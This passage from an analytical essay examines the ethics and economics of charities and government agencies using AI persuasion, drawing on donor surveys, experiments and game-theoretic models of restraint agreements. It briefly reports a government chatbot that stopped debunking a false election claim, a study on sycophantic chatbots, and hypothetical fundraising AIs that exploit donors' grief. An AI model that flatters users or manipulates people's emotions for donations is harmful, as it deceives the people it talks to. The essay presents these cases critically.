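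Some methods may favour the side that wants nothing done. In the public-goods experiment by Møller and colleagues, the discouraging assistant did more harm than the encouraging one did good. The groups were already succeeding in most rounds, so they had less room to improve than to get worse. But the result fits a common difficulty for public-health agencies, which need parents to book an appointment when their opponents only need them to put it off.

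### Both sides think they are the good one

When a well-meaning cause uses methods it would condemn in others, it usually justifies them by saying that its aim is good. If that argument is sound, it is sound for every cause that sincerely believes the same of its own aim. But when two such causes want opposite outcomes, at least one of them is mistaken.

Suppose ten disputes each have two sincere organisations on opposite sides, and all twenty organisations are 90% sure they are right. If that confidence were justified, about eighteen would be right, but at most ten can be. A director can't tell from her own certainty whether her organisation is one of the mistaken ones, because their directors are just as sure.

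This does not mean she should give up. If she has better evidence than her opponents, she should rely on it. But confidence alone is a poor reason to use a method that would work just as well for her opponents, who are as confident as she is.

The idea of a "true side" has limits. The British government accepted that vapes can help adults to stop smoking and that the number of children using them had tripled in three years. Someone can accept both facts and still oppose a ban because they care more about smokers or about adults' freedom to choose. Accuracy can't settle how much weight these concerns deserve, but if the AIs on both sides were accurate, people would at least be disagreeing about the real choice.

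Governments sometimes try to separate sincere causes from those with a vested interest. Under a World Health Organization treaty, Britain must protect its health policy from the tobacco industry, so the vape consultation asked everyone to declare any links to it. The department summarised the views of the 307 respondents who did, but ignored those views when making its decision. That rule can exclude a company, but it doesn't help when both sides mean well, as with Action on Smoking and Health and critics who think its policies will keep people smoking.

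### America.gov

The US government's chatbot, America.gov, raises the same problem for a public body. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026, promising answers only from official sources. According to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The chatbot is meant to inform people, and nobody has shown that its instructions tell it to persuade them.

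Asked about the 2020 election on its first day, the US government's new AI chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won, saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Asked the same question a day later, it said that it did not comment on past elections, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). It still rejected his claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever. Legum called the change in the election answer censorship. The Straits Times said it was unclear whether officials had altered the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

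Doctors had a different worry, about the sources behind the government chatbot's health answers. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and some wrong. Gounder, an epidemiologist, noted that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. One of them is the CDC, whose website has cast doubt since November 2025 on the finding that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot that repeated that page accurately would mislead parents.

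On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor. There is little reason to doubt that he believes he is protecting children, although many doctors consider him a danger to them. His department is therefore a benevolent cause in the same sense as a vaccine charity. Anyone who thinks good intentions justify a health agency's use of a slanted chatbot must also accept his department's use of one.

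The permission would also outlast the people who first used it. Suppose an agency had built the selective vaccine chatbot in 2024, instructed it to raise vaccination rates, and taught parents to trust it. The agency's next leaders could have kept the name, the website and the parents' trust, and changed one paragraph of instructions so that the chatbot raised doubts about vaccines instead. An agency choosing its methods therefore has to consider how its successors, as well as its opponents, could use them.

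The version that answers questions is safer in this respect, because a parent who can ask it for the case on both sides has some chance of noticing if one is left out. An accuracy rule would help more, but somebody has to decide what counts as accurate. In the United States, the CDC used to be the obvious judge of claims about vaccines, but it is now a party to the dispute.

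## Whether one organisation can afford to hold back

The food bank's director could refuse to use the AI whatever the hospice does. In the £1 million contest, her charity would then forgo £137,500 a year if the hospice uses the AI and £262,500 a year if it doesn't. Refusing would pay only if donors noticed and gave the food bank at least that much more in response.

If the hospice uses the AI, the food bank receives £250,000 in gifts and would need 55% more, without spending more on fundraising, to make up for its restraint. If the hospice also holds back, the food bank receives £500,000 and would need 52.5% more. Either rise is a lot to ask of donors. In the gentler version of the contest, where charities spend 18% of gifts on fundraising instead of half, restraint costs about £44,000 or £51,000, depending on what the hospice does, and a rise in gifts of about a tenth would cover it. This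 smaller rise is probably more realistic, since American charities spend close to 18%.

If both charities hold back, neither can stand out as the one without AI. Donors would then have to replace the reward with a penalty, withholding the £262,500 from whichever charity adopted the AI first.

### What donors say

For *Donor Perceptions of AI*, Chappell and Koshy (2026) asked about a thousand American donors the same questions in each of three years, most recently in September 2026.

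| American donors who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would be less likely to give after a charity announces AI use** | 31.4% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| **Would be more likely to give** | 9.0% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| **Are uncomfortable with AI-personalised appeals** | 39.8% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| **Call transparency about AI "very important"** | 69.4% | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| **Are very familiar with AI** | 31.6% | 41.7% | 49.7% |

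Donors' familiarity with AI rose by 18 points in two years, but their reluctance to give to charities that use it did not change, contrary to the common assumption that they will accept AI once they are used to it. A charity that appeals to this reluctance by holding back can therefore expect it to last a while. Each year's sample was new, and the 2024 respondents were older, but the 2025 and 2026 samples were almost identical in age and show the same pattern.

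Chappell and Koshy paid for the survey themselves. According to episode notes from the Responsive Lab Podcast, Koshy advises charities on fundraising and Chappell is chief AI officer at Virtuous, a fundraising-software company. Someone who sells AI to charities has little reason to exaggerate how much donors dislike it. But both also promote careful use of AI as the way to win donors over, so they benefit from finding that donors are worried and open to reassurance.

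British opinion looks harsher. YouGov's *Bots for good?*, the company's own research published in November 2026, reports a survey of 2,097 UK adults. It found that 59% considered it unacceptable for charities to use AI to personalise appeals based on a donor's past gifts, and 14% considered it acceptable. No use of AI won majority approval, as Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) pointed out. Summarising research for staff came closest, at 42%. YouGov did not ask what people would do about uses they found unacceptable, and it surveyed the general public, many of whom give little.

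The American question comes closer to measuring donations, but "less likely to give" could mean anything from skipping one appeal to leaving for good. When only the hospice uses the AI, it receives £750,000 in gifts, and 18% of that would have to move to the food bank to compensate it for holding back. If all donors give similar amounts, well over half of the 32.3% would have to stop giving to the hospice and give the whole sum to the food bank instead. This ignores the 11% who would give the hospice more. In the gentler contest, 7% of the hospice's gifts would have to move, which would take a little under a quarter of the same group. That is possible, but it still assumes that the money goes to the food bank rather than the donkey sanctuary.

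### What donors do

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Almost 95% of those told that an AI had written it believed the label.

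The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Readers told about the AI ended up 0.1 points more supportive than readers told nothing, and the true difference could plausibly be up to about two points either way. The label did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, older readers responded about three points less well to the AI label than to the human one, which matters to a hospice if its donors are mostly retired.

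In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British chatbot experiment, labels also had no effect in conversation. The likely reason is that at least 98% of participants in every group, labelled or not, knew they were talking to an AI. If a donor already suspects that the hospice's friendly texts come from a machine, they learn nothing from a label and have no new reason to prefer the food bank.

People did react when deciding whether to give money or click a link. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where people pay in advance for products and creative projects, began requiring creators to say how they had used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after the rule began. Projects connected with AI raised 39.8% less than they otherwise would have and attracted 23.9% fewer backers.

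That figure probably overstates the effect of disclosure. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained certain keywords. About 15% of projects met that test, but only about 6% of projects after the change carried a disclosure. Many of the projects they counted as AI-related may therefore have disclosed nothing, and some of the fall could reflect backers tiring of AI products. Backers are also buying something, and may worry that a creator who relied on AI won't deliver it.

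The evidence on charities supports the same conclusion. MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*, a post by the charitable-giving professor Russell James, describes experiments that Zhao, Zhou and Chen published in 2026. On Facebook, labelling the image in a charity's appeal as AI-generated cut clicks by about 25%. In other tests, people who learned that a charity used AI intended to give less, because the charity seemed less sincere and more interested in meeting its targets. The same disclosure did not hurt a company raising money for a children's charity.

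These results are consistent if a label mainly affects whether people engage with a message at all. Gallegos and colleagues paid people to read the message, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a Facebook user can scroll past. Donors may also judge an argument by its content but a gift by their relationship with the charity, which would explain why labels hurt charities and not companies. Labels can also make people like an AI less without making it less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a warning that a chatbot tended to flatter its users lowered their trust in it and their wish to come back, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A charity that measures only the first conversation would miss the drop in trust and in willingness to return.

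So there may be a penalty for visible AI use, and with it a reward for restraint, but that reward is easy to lose. In one of the follow-up tests James describes, the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children", and the penalty disappeared. The hospice could quickly add a similar explanation to its emails.

### Restraint that nobody can see

Donors can't reward restraint that they don't notice. When Gallegos and colleagues didn't tell readers who had written a message, 39% thought a person had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A donor comparing a letter from the food bank with an email from the hospice is in much the same position.

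The food bank can say that people write its letters, but so can a charity whose letters come from an AI. Donors can trust the claim only if lying costs a charity more than it brings in. Suppose a "no AI conversations" label would bring any charity that carries it £150,000, and an auditor catches one cheat in five. A charity that uses the AI and takes the label has a four in five chance of collecting the £150,000. Cheating therefore pays unless getting caught costs the charity more than £600,000. If the auditor caught half the cheats, a loss of more than £150,000 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable.

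A charity's refusal to use AI is hard to audit, because the auditor has to establish that none was used in any of the charity's channels. The charity itself may not know. In October 2026 the National Trust, a British conservation charity, paused all its TikTok advertising after AI-generated adverts appeared in its name, which it blamed on an automated feature of the platform. According to Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026), a marketing executive at another organisation said that head office had told the people running local accounts that AI was banned. Checking how a charity uses AI is easier, since the software company can keep the AI's instructions and every conversation.

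Donors don't seem to care much about third-party audits. When Chappell and Koshy asked what would reassure them, human review of AI decisions and a clear public explanation ranked highest in all three years, and audits ranked lower. A charity can provide both of the top-ranked measures by itself, so it can also fake them.

Some donors listen to outside monitors. The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* reports a December 2025 survey of more than 1,500 American adults by Give.org, a charity monitor with an interest in the result. Of those surveyed, 59% usually look for information before giving, and 39% of that group, or 23% of everyone surveyed, are most influenced by third-party monitors. If a third of that 23% turned away from a charity that used AI, as the American donors say they would, about 7% of the hospice's donors would leave. In the harsher contest, if all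 their gifts went to the food bank, that would be worth about £56,000, less than half of what restraint costs. In the gentler one, it would be worth about £44,000, almost exactly the cost. But real donors would move only part of their money, and audits cost money too.

### Giving up only part of the method

A charity can use some AI fundraising techniques without using them all, and the ones the public most dislikes are not always the ones that make the fundraising work.

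| What the charity gives up | What it probably loses | What donors and the public say |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts about each donor in the AI's instructions** | About half a point of opinion change on a 100-point scale | 59% of UK adults find AI-personalised appeals unacceptable |
| **Letting the AI pass as a person** | Little or no persuasive power, but perhaps some clicks and gifts | 70.2% of American donors are concerned about bots portrayed as humans |
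| **Silence about the AI's aim and instructions** | About half of its effect on opinions | 77.0% of American donors call transparency very important |
| **AI conversations altogether** | £137,500 or £262,500 in the harsher contest | 32.3% of American donors are less likely to give after a charity announces AI use |

The option in the top row is the best value, though fundraisers may believe otherwise. Chappell warns in *Counterfeit Generosity* that an AI's advantage over human persuaders grows as it learns more about people, but the experiment behind that warning no longer shows a significant result after a correction.

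Not pretending to be human costs a charity nearly as little. In the American survey, concern about bots posing as people was 20 points higher than concern about any other use of AI, while only 36.1% were concerned about support chatbots. Donors can also notice both kinds of restraint, since a named AI is visible in every message and they can feel it when a charity asks less often. In Civil Society's *Third of charity supporters consider stopping due to pushy messages, research finds* (2026), 34% of 1,626 UK supporters had considered giving up on a charity because its messages felt guilt-heavy or pushy, and 30% said charities asked them for more money too often. Manifesto, an agency that sells digital services to charities, commissioned the research. Supporters who consider stopping may still give, as the Dutch donors did who found charity letters irritating but gave as much as before.

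### Who pays for clean hands

If the hospice gives up £137,500, its patients lose 5,500 hours of nursing at £25 an hour. A director who refuses to use the AI so that she can feel better about herself imposes that loss on patients who never asked her to refuse. This is the strongest argument against restraint, and it holds for the hospice's own patients.

It is less clearly right about everyone who needs help, because in the contest most of what the AI wins for one charity comes from the other. If the hospice already uses the AI, the food bank's choice has these effects.

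| | Food bank nets | Hospice nets | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food bank holds back** | £12,500 | £512,500 | £525,000 |
| **Food bank uses the AI too** | £150,000 | £150,000 | £300,000 |

Holding back costs the food bank's clients £137,500 and saves the hospice's patients £362,500. A director who cared equally about both groups would therefore hold back. She would also hold back in the gentler contest, where about £107,000 is at stake. If neither charity has the AI yet, she has a small reason to adopt it in the harsher contest, because the hospice would then cut its own fundraising and the two charities would net £25,000 more between them. In the gentler contest, adopting it would cost them £93,000.

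That reasoning depends on a fixed pool of donations. Gayle and Harrison estimated that about three-quarters of the extra money a charity raises comes from outside the charities they studied. If the same is true of money raised with AI, most of what the food bank gives up is money the hospice would never have received, and the food bank's clients have a legitimate complaint. The food bank's trustees also have a duty to its purposes and none to the hospice's, so they may reject the sum in the last column even if they find it persuasive.

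The "clean hands" argument also assumes that an organisation's other methods are ethical. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the value of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, and much ordinary advocacy is selective or misleading. A charity that turns down an accurate AI and keeps sending guilt-heavy letters is not treating its donors any better.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The hospice will message the same donors whether or not the food bank does, so the food bank's refusal seems to protect nobody. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, because it assumes that others would replace any one person's contribution to a harm.

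Holding back prevents no harm if other charities fully replace the persuasion that one gives up. If a donor reads one appeal a week and ignores the others, for example, the food bank's AI only decides whose name is on it. But in the contest between the food bank and the hospice, each charity that adopts the AI costs both of them £50,000 in lost trust, so the food bank's adoption does £100,000 of damage on top of the hospice's. Replacement among real charities seems to be partial. Gayle and Harrison estimated that when a new competitor arrives, the others cut their fundraising by less than the newcomer adds, which suggests that when one charity holds back, the others fill only some of the gap.

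Even if others would do everything an organisation declines to do, that may not settle whether it should hold back. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons and could take a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and the weapons will arrive sooner. Williams thought that judging the choice only by its results missed something, because it asks George to treat his convictions as one more input. A food bank whose founders promised donors a personal relationship might reasonably object on the same grounds to handing that relationship to a machine.

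An appeal to integrity is a good reason to refuse manipulation and false claims, but a weak reason to refuse all AI. If the AI looks for a widow's grief and uses it to get a donation, the food bank wrongs her, and the meals her £20 would buy don't make up for that. Nor does the fact that the hospice would have done the same. If the AI answers questions honestly and openly as an AI, nobody is wronged in that way, and the director only has to weigh the effects on money and trust.

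### Asking what everyone should do

The contest assumes that each director takes the other's choice as given and picks her own best reply. In *How we cooperate … perhaps* (2015), the economist John Roemer thinks that people who cooperate instead each ask, "what action would I most like all of us to take?", and do that. He calls this Kantian optimisation, after Kant's rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

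Each director would rather that neither charity used the AI than that both did, so both hold back. Neither has to care about the other's beneficiaries. Roemer insists on this because he thinks cooperation is easier to explain by people's understanding that they are in the same boat than by their kindness.

If the pool of donations is fixed at £1 million, the method implies that each director would like both charities to spend nothing on fundraising, since they would still split the whole pool. But few people would give if nobody asked. So suppose instead that total gifts are £1,000 times the square root of the two charities' combined spending in pounds, and that each charity receives a share in proportion to its spending.

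| Each director asks | Each spends | Total gifts | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is my best reply to the other's budget?** | £281,250 | £750,000 | £93,750 |
| **What budget would I want us both to choose?** | £125,000 | £500,000 | £125,000 |

The lower budget comes from assuming that each charity spends the same amount, *h*. Each then receives half of 1,000√(2*h*) and has 500√(2*h*) − *h* left after fundraising costs, which is largest when *h* is £125,000. Roemer's question therefore leads the charities to spend less on fundraising, but not to stop. Together they receive £250,000 less in gifts but have £62,500 more left for their work.

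Kantian optimisation is a good way to find a fair level of restraint, but a poor guide to what happens if only one director uses it, because a rival hospice that keeps choosing whatever serves it best, given what the others do, will take most of the gifts. Economists still disagree about whether Kantian optimisation is rational or simply moral.

Charities also differ in their positions, and Roemer notes that a single answer typically exists only where everyone's position is the same. A new food bank with no donor list might want every charity to use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones, and that could matter more to the food bank than the damage to donors' trust. The hospice, with thirty years of loyal supporters, would want no charity to use AI, and each organisation could sincerely recommend its own policy to everyone.

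### When the most optimistic charity decides

Even without rivalry, directors could disagree about whether the AI does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, but judge an action separately and can each take it alone. A harmful action will go ahead if just one member wrongly judges it beneficial, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

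Let *p* be the chance that any one member wrongly thinks the action is good. In a group of *N*, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true harm is as large as a typical error of judgement, each charity has about a 16% chance (*p*) of acting, even if it is neither greedy nor careless. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% if four charities are deciding and 97% if twenty are.

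With twenty charities, it is nearly always true that "someone else will do it anyway", even when the idea is bad. So the fact that another charity is about to go ahead is very weak evidence that going ahead is wise.

The model fits AI persuasion imperfectly. In the model, one actor can cause the whole effect, as when a scientist publishes a dangerous discovery. If one of twenty charities adopts an AI fundraiser, it causes only its own share of the damage, and on these numbers about three would adopt one. The curse applies in full when one charity's action affects all the others, for example by causing a scandal that makes donors distrust all charity chatbots.

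Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Members of the group can share their evidence, and each can consider whether she is too optimistic by asking what it would mean if everyone else had looked at the same facts and decided not to act. On one set of assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate of the benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates. Members can also follow the group's decision while privately disagreeing with it.

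This advice is useful to a hospice director considering live AI conversations in late 2026. Most charities have not adopted them, and she should find out whether they declined for a reason or never considered it. But if most charities were using AI fundraisers, the same principle could favour adopting them too. The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good. If ten health charities all had to sign up to a shared, accurate vaccine chatbot, the most pessimistic one would decide for the rest.

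*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by a critic, points out that even the philosophers behind the principle concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Some people who break ranks are telling the truth. A charity director who published her AI's full instructions, when other charities would rather not be asked about theirs, would also be acting alone. She might lose about half of the AI's effect, but donors could check the instructions.

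## When charities' agreements to hold back are stable

A food bank that would lose too many donations by holding back alone may be able to hold back if the hospice does too. In the £1 million contest, each director chooses only once and gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so such a promise is worth little. But real charities write to the same donors year after year, so a director tempted to break a promise has to consider what the other will do next year.

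### How much next year has to count

Suppose the directors agree that neither charity will use AI conversations. Each also decides that if the other breaks the agreement, she will use the AI herself permanently from the following year. While the agreement holds, each charity nets £250,000 a year. If the hospice breaks it, the hospice nets £512,500 that year and £150,000 in every later year. Breaking the agreement therefore gains the hospice £262,500 once and costs it £100,000 a year from then on.

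Let *w* be the value that the hospice's director puts on a pound next year compared with a pound now. If *w* is 0.9, a pound next year is worth 90p to her and a pound the year after is worth 81p. Losing £100,000 in every later year is then as bad as losing this much today:

100,000 × (*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = 100,000 × *w*/(1 − *w*).

She keeps the agreement if that is at least £262,500, which requires

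*w* ≥ 262,500/362,500 ≈ 0.72.

The food bank's threat is believable because its best reply to a hospice that uses the AI is to use it too. In the gentler contest, where breaking the agreement gains a charity only £51,000 in the first year, the threshold falls to 0.34.

*w* depends on both how much the director values next year's money and the chance that the agreement will still matter to her then. Most people are patient enough to meet the condition, since they value next year's money at well over 72% of this year's. But a director who is perfectly patient and sees a 28% chance each year that she will change jobs or that one of the charities will close has a *w* of 0.72, which is on the borderline. Trustees who expect the hospice to outlast its director should be better than she is at keeping the agreement.

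Retaliating forever is also risky, since the food bank might mistake a bad year for a breach and end a good agreement needlessly. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter a breach. If both directors have a *w* of 0.9, four years of retaliation cost the hospice the equivalent of about £310,000 today, which is more than it gains from the breach. Three years cost it about £244,000, which is less than it gains. The directors could therefore agree to resume the agreement after four years of retaliation.

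False suspicions are more likely to end an agreement in a larger group. Suppose each charity has a 5% chance a year of wrongly appearing to have broken the agreement. If any suspicion ends the agreement, two charities have about a 10% chance of losing it in a given year, and twenty charities have a 64% chance.

### A breach that nobody notices

Cheating becomes more attractive the longer it goes undetected. The threshold of 0.72 assumes that the food bank responds after one year. If the food bank takes four years to find out, the hospice collects the extra £262,500 four times before it loses anything, and the condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.72.

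| Years before the food bank responds | Lowest *w* at which the agreement holds | The same in the gentler contest |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| **2** | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| **4** | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| **8** | 0.96 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.92, even a perfectly patient director will cheat if she thinks the arrangement has more than an 8% chance of ending each year, and few directors can be confident that the risk is that low.

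In the harsher contest, the food bank's gifts would fall by half, so it would know that something was wrong. In the gentler one, they would fall by about a fifth, from £500,000 to £402,000. A recession, a dull Christmas appeal or a new animal shelter could cause the same drop, so the food bank would need evidence of the cause before it accused anyone.

That evidence is hard to get. Everybody can see a television appeal, and a printed letter is the same for every donor, but an AI holds a different private conversation with each one. The food bank could ask ten volunteers to join the hospice's list as ordinary donors. If the hospice cheats with one AI agent of the size that Blackbaud sells, the agent will write to about 1,200 of the 10,000 people on the list, and there is a 72% chance that at least one volunteer will hear from it. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of readers attributed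 an unlabelled AI message to an AI. If the volunteers are no better at recognising one, the overall chance that any of them suspects the truth is about 32%, and suspicion alone would not prove that the hospice had cheated.

The hospice can also break its agreement gradually, without deciding to. Its staff might begin by checking every reply the AI drafts, then check one in ten, then none. Donors would notice no change, and the director might not be able to say when the hospice broke the agreement.

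### A model of charities in alliance

In the example so far, the food bank has punished the hospice on purpose. Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2014), in *Brothers in alms*, asked whether charities' ordinary reactions to one another would hold an agreement together. Their model assumes that members of an alliance can commit to an agreed level of fundraising, so nobody cheats in secret. The question is whether any member would rather leave openly.

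Donors in the model enjoy giving to each charity, but each extra pound pleases them less as they give more, to that charity or in total. A number *γ* measures how different the charities seem to donors. When *γ* is low, as it might be for two charities feeding the same refugees, a gift to one largely replaces a gift to the other.

Each charity's founder divides a fixed amount of time between asking for money and doing the charity's work. The charity's output is its money, after costs, multiplied by the time she spends on the work. If she spent all her time asking, the charity would produce nothing, however much money it raised.

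A charity's appeals make donors more willing to give to it, and they can also affect other charities. An appeal from Greenpeace might make someone care more about the environment and so respond to one from the World Wildlife Fund. The number *Δ* measures this spillover, and is negative if appeals mostly annoy people and put them off other charities.

One charity's fundraising harms the others when *γ* × *Δ* is less than 1, and helps them when it is more. When rivals' appeals take money from a charity, its founder has less to spend, so each hour she puts into the charity's work achieves less. She therefore gives up less by spending that hour on fundraising, and does more of it. In this model, when one charity's fundraising harms the others, it also leads them to fundraise more, so their efforts are strategic complements.

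Whether that reaction protects an alliance depends on what happens when a member leaves. Aldashev and colleagues consider two rules. Under the unanimity rule, one departure dissolves the alliance and every charity goes back to fundraising alone. Under the aggregative rule, which they think is closer to how most umbrella groups work, the remaining members stay together.

Their example of four identical charities shows the difference. Let *β* be the donations a charity loses when one rival fundraises for an hour, divided by the donations it gains from an hour of its own fundraising. Working through the example at two values of *β*, with output multiplied by a thousand, gives these results for each charity.

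| | Modest harm (*β* = 0.1) | Severe harm (*β* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **All four cooperate** | 175 | 62.5 |
| **One leaves, three stay together** | Leaver 176, each of the others 172 | Leaver 58, each of the others 48 |
| **All four act alone** | 170 | 40 |

Under the unanimity rule, a member that leaves ends up in the bottom row, which is worse than cooperating in both columns. Under the aggregative rule, it ends up in the middle row, so it gains a little money by leaving when the harm is modest and loses money when the harm is severe.

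This happens because of how the other charities react. While all four cooperate, each founder spends half her time fundraising. If one charity leaves when *β* is 0.1, the founders of the other three raise that share to only 54%. When *β* is 0.25, they raise it to 69%, and the charity that left loses more to their appeals than it gains from being free of the agreement. A charity no longer gains by leaving once *β* reaches about 0.19, and the largest value the model allows with four charities is 0.33. With more charities, *β* has to be closer to its largest value for an alliance of all of them to be stable.

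Loyalty can therefore weaken an agreement. If everyone knows that the remaining members will keep their word after one leaves, a charity loses less by leaving. Aldashev and colleagues call this paradoxical, and it applies to the hospice and its neighbours. A director who says "we will never use AI, whatever anyone else does" may deserve admiration, but she makes it safer for the others to start using it.

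Groups of members can also break away together, which makes an alliance less stable. Small alliances do better than large ones because they benefit from the large alliance's restraint while holding back less themselves. Aldashev and colleagues found that a rule letting members leave only if a majority left together would restore full cooperation. Charities could write such a rule, but they would find it hard to enforce against a member that stopped taking part.

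### Could better targeting help agreements hold?

In this model, an alliance of all the charities is most stable when donors already know the cause, see the charities as very similar, and receive appeals only if they are likely to give. Each condition makes one charity's appeals help the others less or harm them more. For example, a hospice's letter to every house in town may remind someone of the food bank, but a message to only the forty people most likely to give to the hospice will remind hardly anyone of it.

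Better targeting could make agreements more stable, because a charity outside an agreement would fare worse once everyone started competing. Aldashev and colleagues predicted that online fundraising based on people's past searches would have this effect, and suggested that a government could encourage cooperation by subsidising targeted appeals. If so, an AI good at picking likely donors would make it easier for charities to agree to hold back, even though it also gives them more to compete for.

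This deterrent may well fail when an AI does the asking. Rivals fight back because an hour spent on the charity's work has become less valuable, so the founder loses less by spending it on asking instead. An AI takes up almost none of the founder's time, so that reason for fighting back mostly disappears.

An AI that only chose whom to ask might stabilise an agreement, but the fundraising agents now on sale also talk to donors. They can explain why the hospice is unlike any other charity, which would raise *γ* and weaken the deterrent.

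The field evidence is a more serious problem for the 2014 model. Gayle and Harrison found that American charities' appeals mostly harm their rivals, and that the rivals mostly respond by doing less. The model rules out that combination, because in it a charity harmed by its rivals' appeals always does more fundraising. Gayle and Harrison allow rivals' appeals to make a charity's own appeals less effective, whereas in the 2014 model an extra hour of asking raises the same amount however much the rivals ask.

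If Gayle and Harrison are right, the rivals of a charity that leaves an agreement to limit budgets will cut back, so their ordinary behaviour won't punish it. Gayle and Harrison nevertheless cite the 2014 paper as showing that charities need strategic substitutes to cooperate, which is the opposite of its finding.

Their own estimates suggest that cooperation would still be worthwhile, and that most of the saving would come from agreements within one sector. They estimate that budgets are 23% higher than they would be if the charities in each sector set them jointly, and 27% higher than if all the charities in an area did.

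Public funding may also affect whether these agreements hold. In the model in Hagen (2024), *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, charities without government grants respond to a rival's appeals with more of their own, while a charity whose grant exceeds its fixed costs can respond with fewer. By that reasoning, a hospice with a large government contract would be less likely to increase its appeals in response to a rival's than a food bank that relies on donations.

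An agreement about method, such as not using AI conversations, may be easier to protect than one about budgets, such as sending fewer letters. Once the hospice uses the AI, the food bank does better by using it too, which punishes the hospice for its breach. The prospect of this response deters the hospice, provided the food bank can find out about the breach. A promise to send fewer letters may lack this deterrent.

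### World Vision's Christmas broadcast

On 21 December 1984, during the Ethiopian famine, the American charity World Vision broadcast a Christmas special across Australia asking viewers for money. It had explicitly agreed not to use television specials of this kind to compete with the Australian Council of Churches' traditional Christmas Bowl appeal. The journalist Graham Hancock, whose 1989 account Aldashev and colleagues quote, wrote that the tactic succeeded and that World Vision had become the largest voluntary agency in Australia. Hancock was a fierce critic of aid charities, and World Vision might have grown anyway.

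Anyone with a television could see this breach, so secrecy doesn't explain it, but the famine may. If the famine tripled the gain from breaking an agreement that year, from £262,500 to £787,500 in the figures used above, *w* would have to be at least 0.89 instead of 0.72 for the agreement to hold, even with a response the next year. Agreements to hold back are most fragile in a crisis, when donors are most generous. For the same reason, a hospice might keep its promise for five years and break it in the winter it nearly closes.

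Aldashev and colleagues have given two explanations of the case. In 2014 they argued that the famine made the charities look alike to donors, which should have helped the agreement, but that 1980s fundraising was so poorly targeted that the deterrent stayed weak. In *Brothers in Alms*, an earlier version of the work, Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2010) instead argued that such a breach pays when rivals respond by sharply cutting their own fundraising.

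The two explanations have different implications for AI persuasion. Precise targeting would have made World Vision hesitate under the later explanation, but under the earlier one it would have mattered only if it changed how the other charities reacted. Gayle and Harrison's evidence fits the earlier explanation better.

### The Disasters Emergency Committee

In the early 1960s, British aid charities behaved much like World Vision. Oxfam appealed directly to the churches despite having agreed with Christian Aid not to. In 1963 War on Want won a television appeal after an earthquake in Skopje and raised over £380,000, having asked for £100,000. The other charities were jealous, and War on Want struggled to handle the money.

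That December, five of these rivals formed the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC) to make joint appeals on television. It has lasted more than sixty years. According to the DEC's *Who we are*, it now has 15 members and has raised £2.4 billion through 78 appeals.

The case partly fits the model, because after an earthquake donors see the charities as doing the same job for the same people. Aldashev and colleagues note that their examples of successful joint appeals come from such emergencies. But the model leaves out another reason for the DEC's members to stay. A charity that left would lose the airtime that broadcasters give the committee, which no member could get alone.

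The DEC uses a formula to give each member between 3% and 20% of an appeal, according to its *How we spend and allocate your money*. The average appeal has raised about £31 million, so a 3% share would be worth over £900,000.

A benefit of this kind makes an agreement easier to keep. Suppose the hospice and the food bank each gained £100,000 a year from a joint campaign, and lost it for good if either broke the agreement. The threshold for *w* would fall from 0.72 to 0.57. If a breach took four years to discover, the threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.87.

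The DEC is weaker evidence that charities can agree to ask for less. Its strategy summary gives its purpose as joint fundraising "in order to maximise the funds raised" (DEC, 2024). The DEC's formula for dividing the money takes account of each member's own fundraising capacity in Britain, so a member that let its fundraising shrink could receive a smaller share. The DEC's *Explained* describes the appeals as "time-limited emergency appeals", and members still compete for gifts to their other work.

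The Belgian equivalent gives its members a better reason to hold back. Aldashev and colleagues describe an umbrella body, set up in 1966, that awards points to member charities for taking part in joint fundraising and divides the year's proceeds according to the points. A member that puts its effort into its own appeals instead of the joint ones gets a smaller share.

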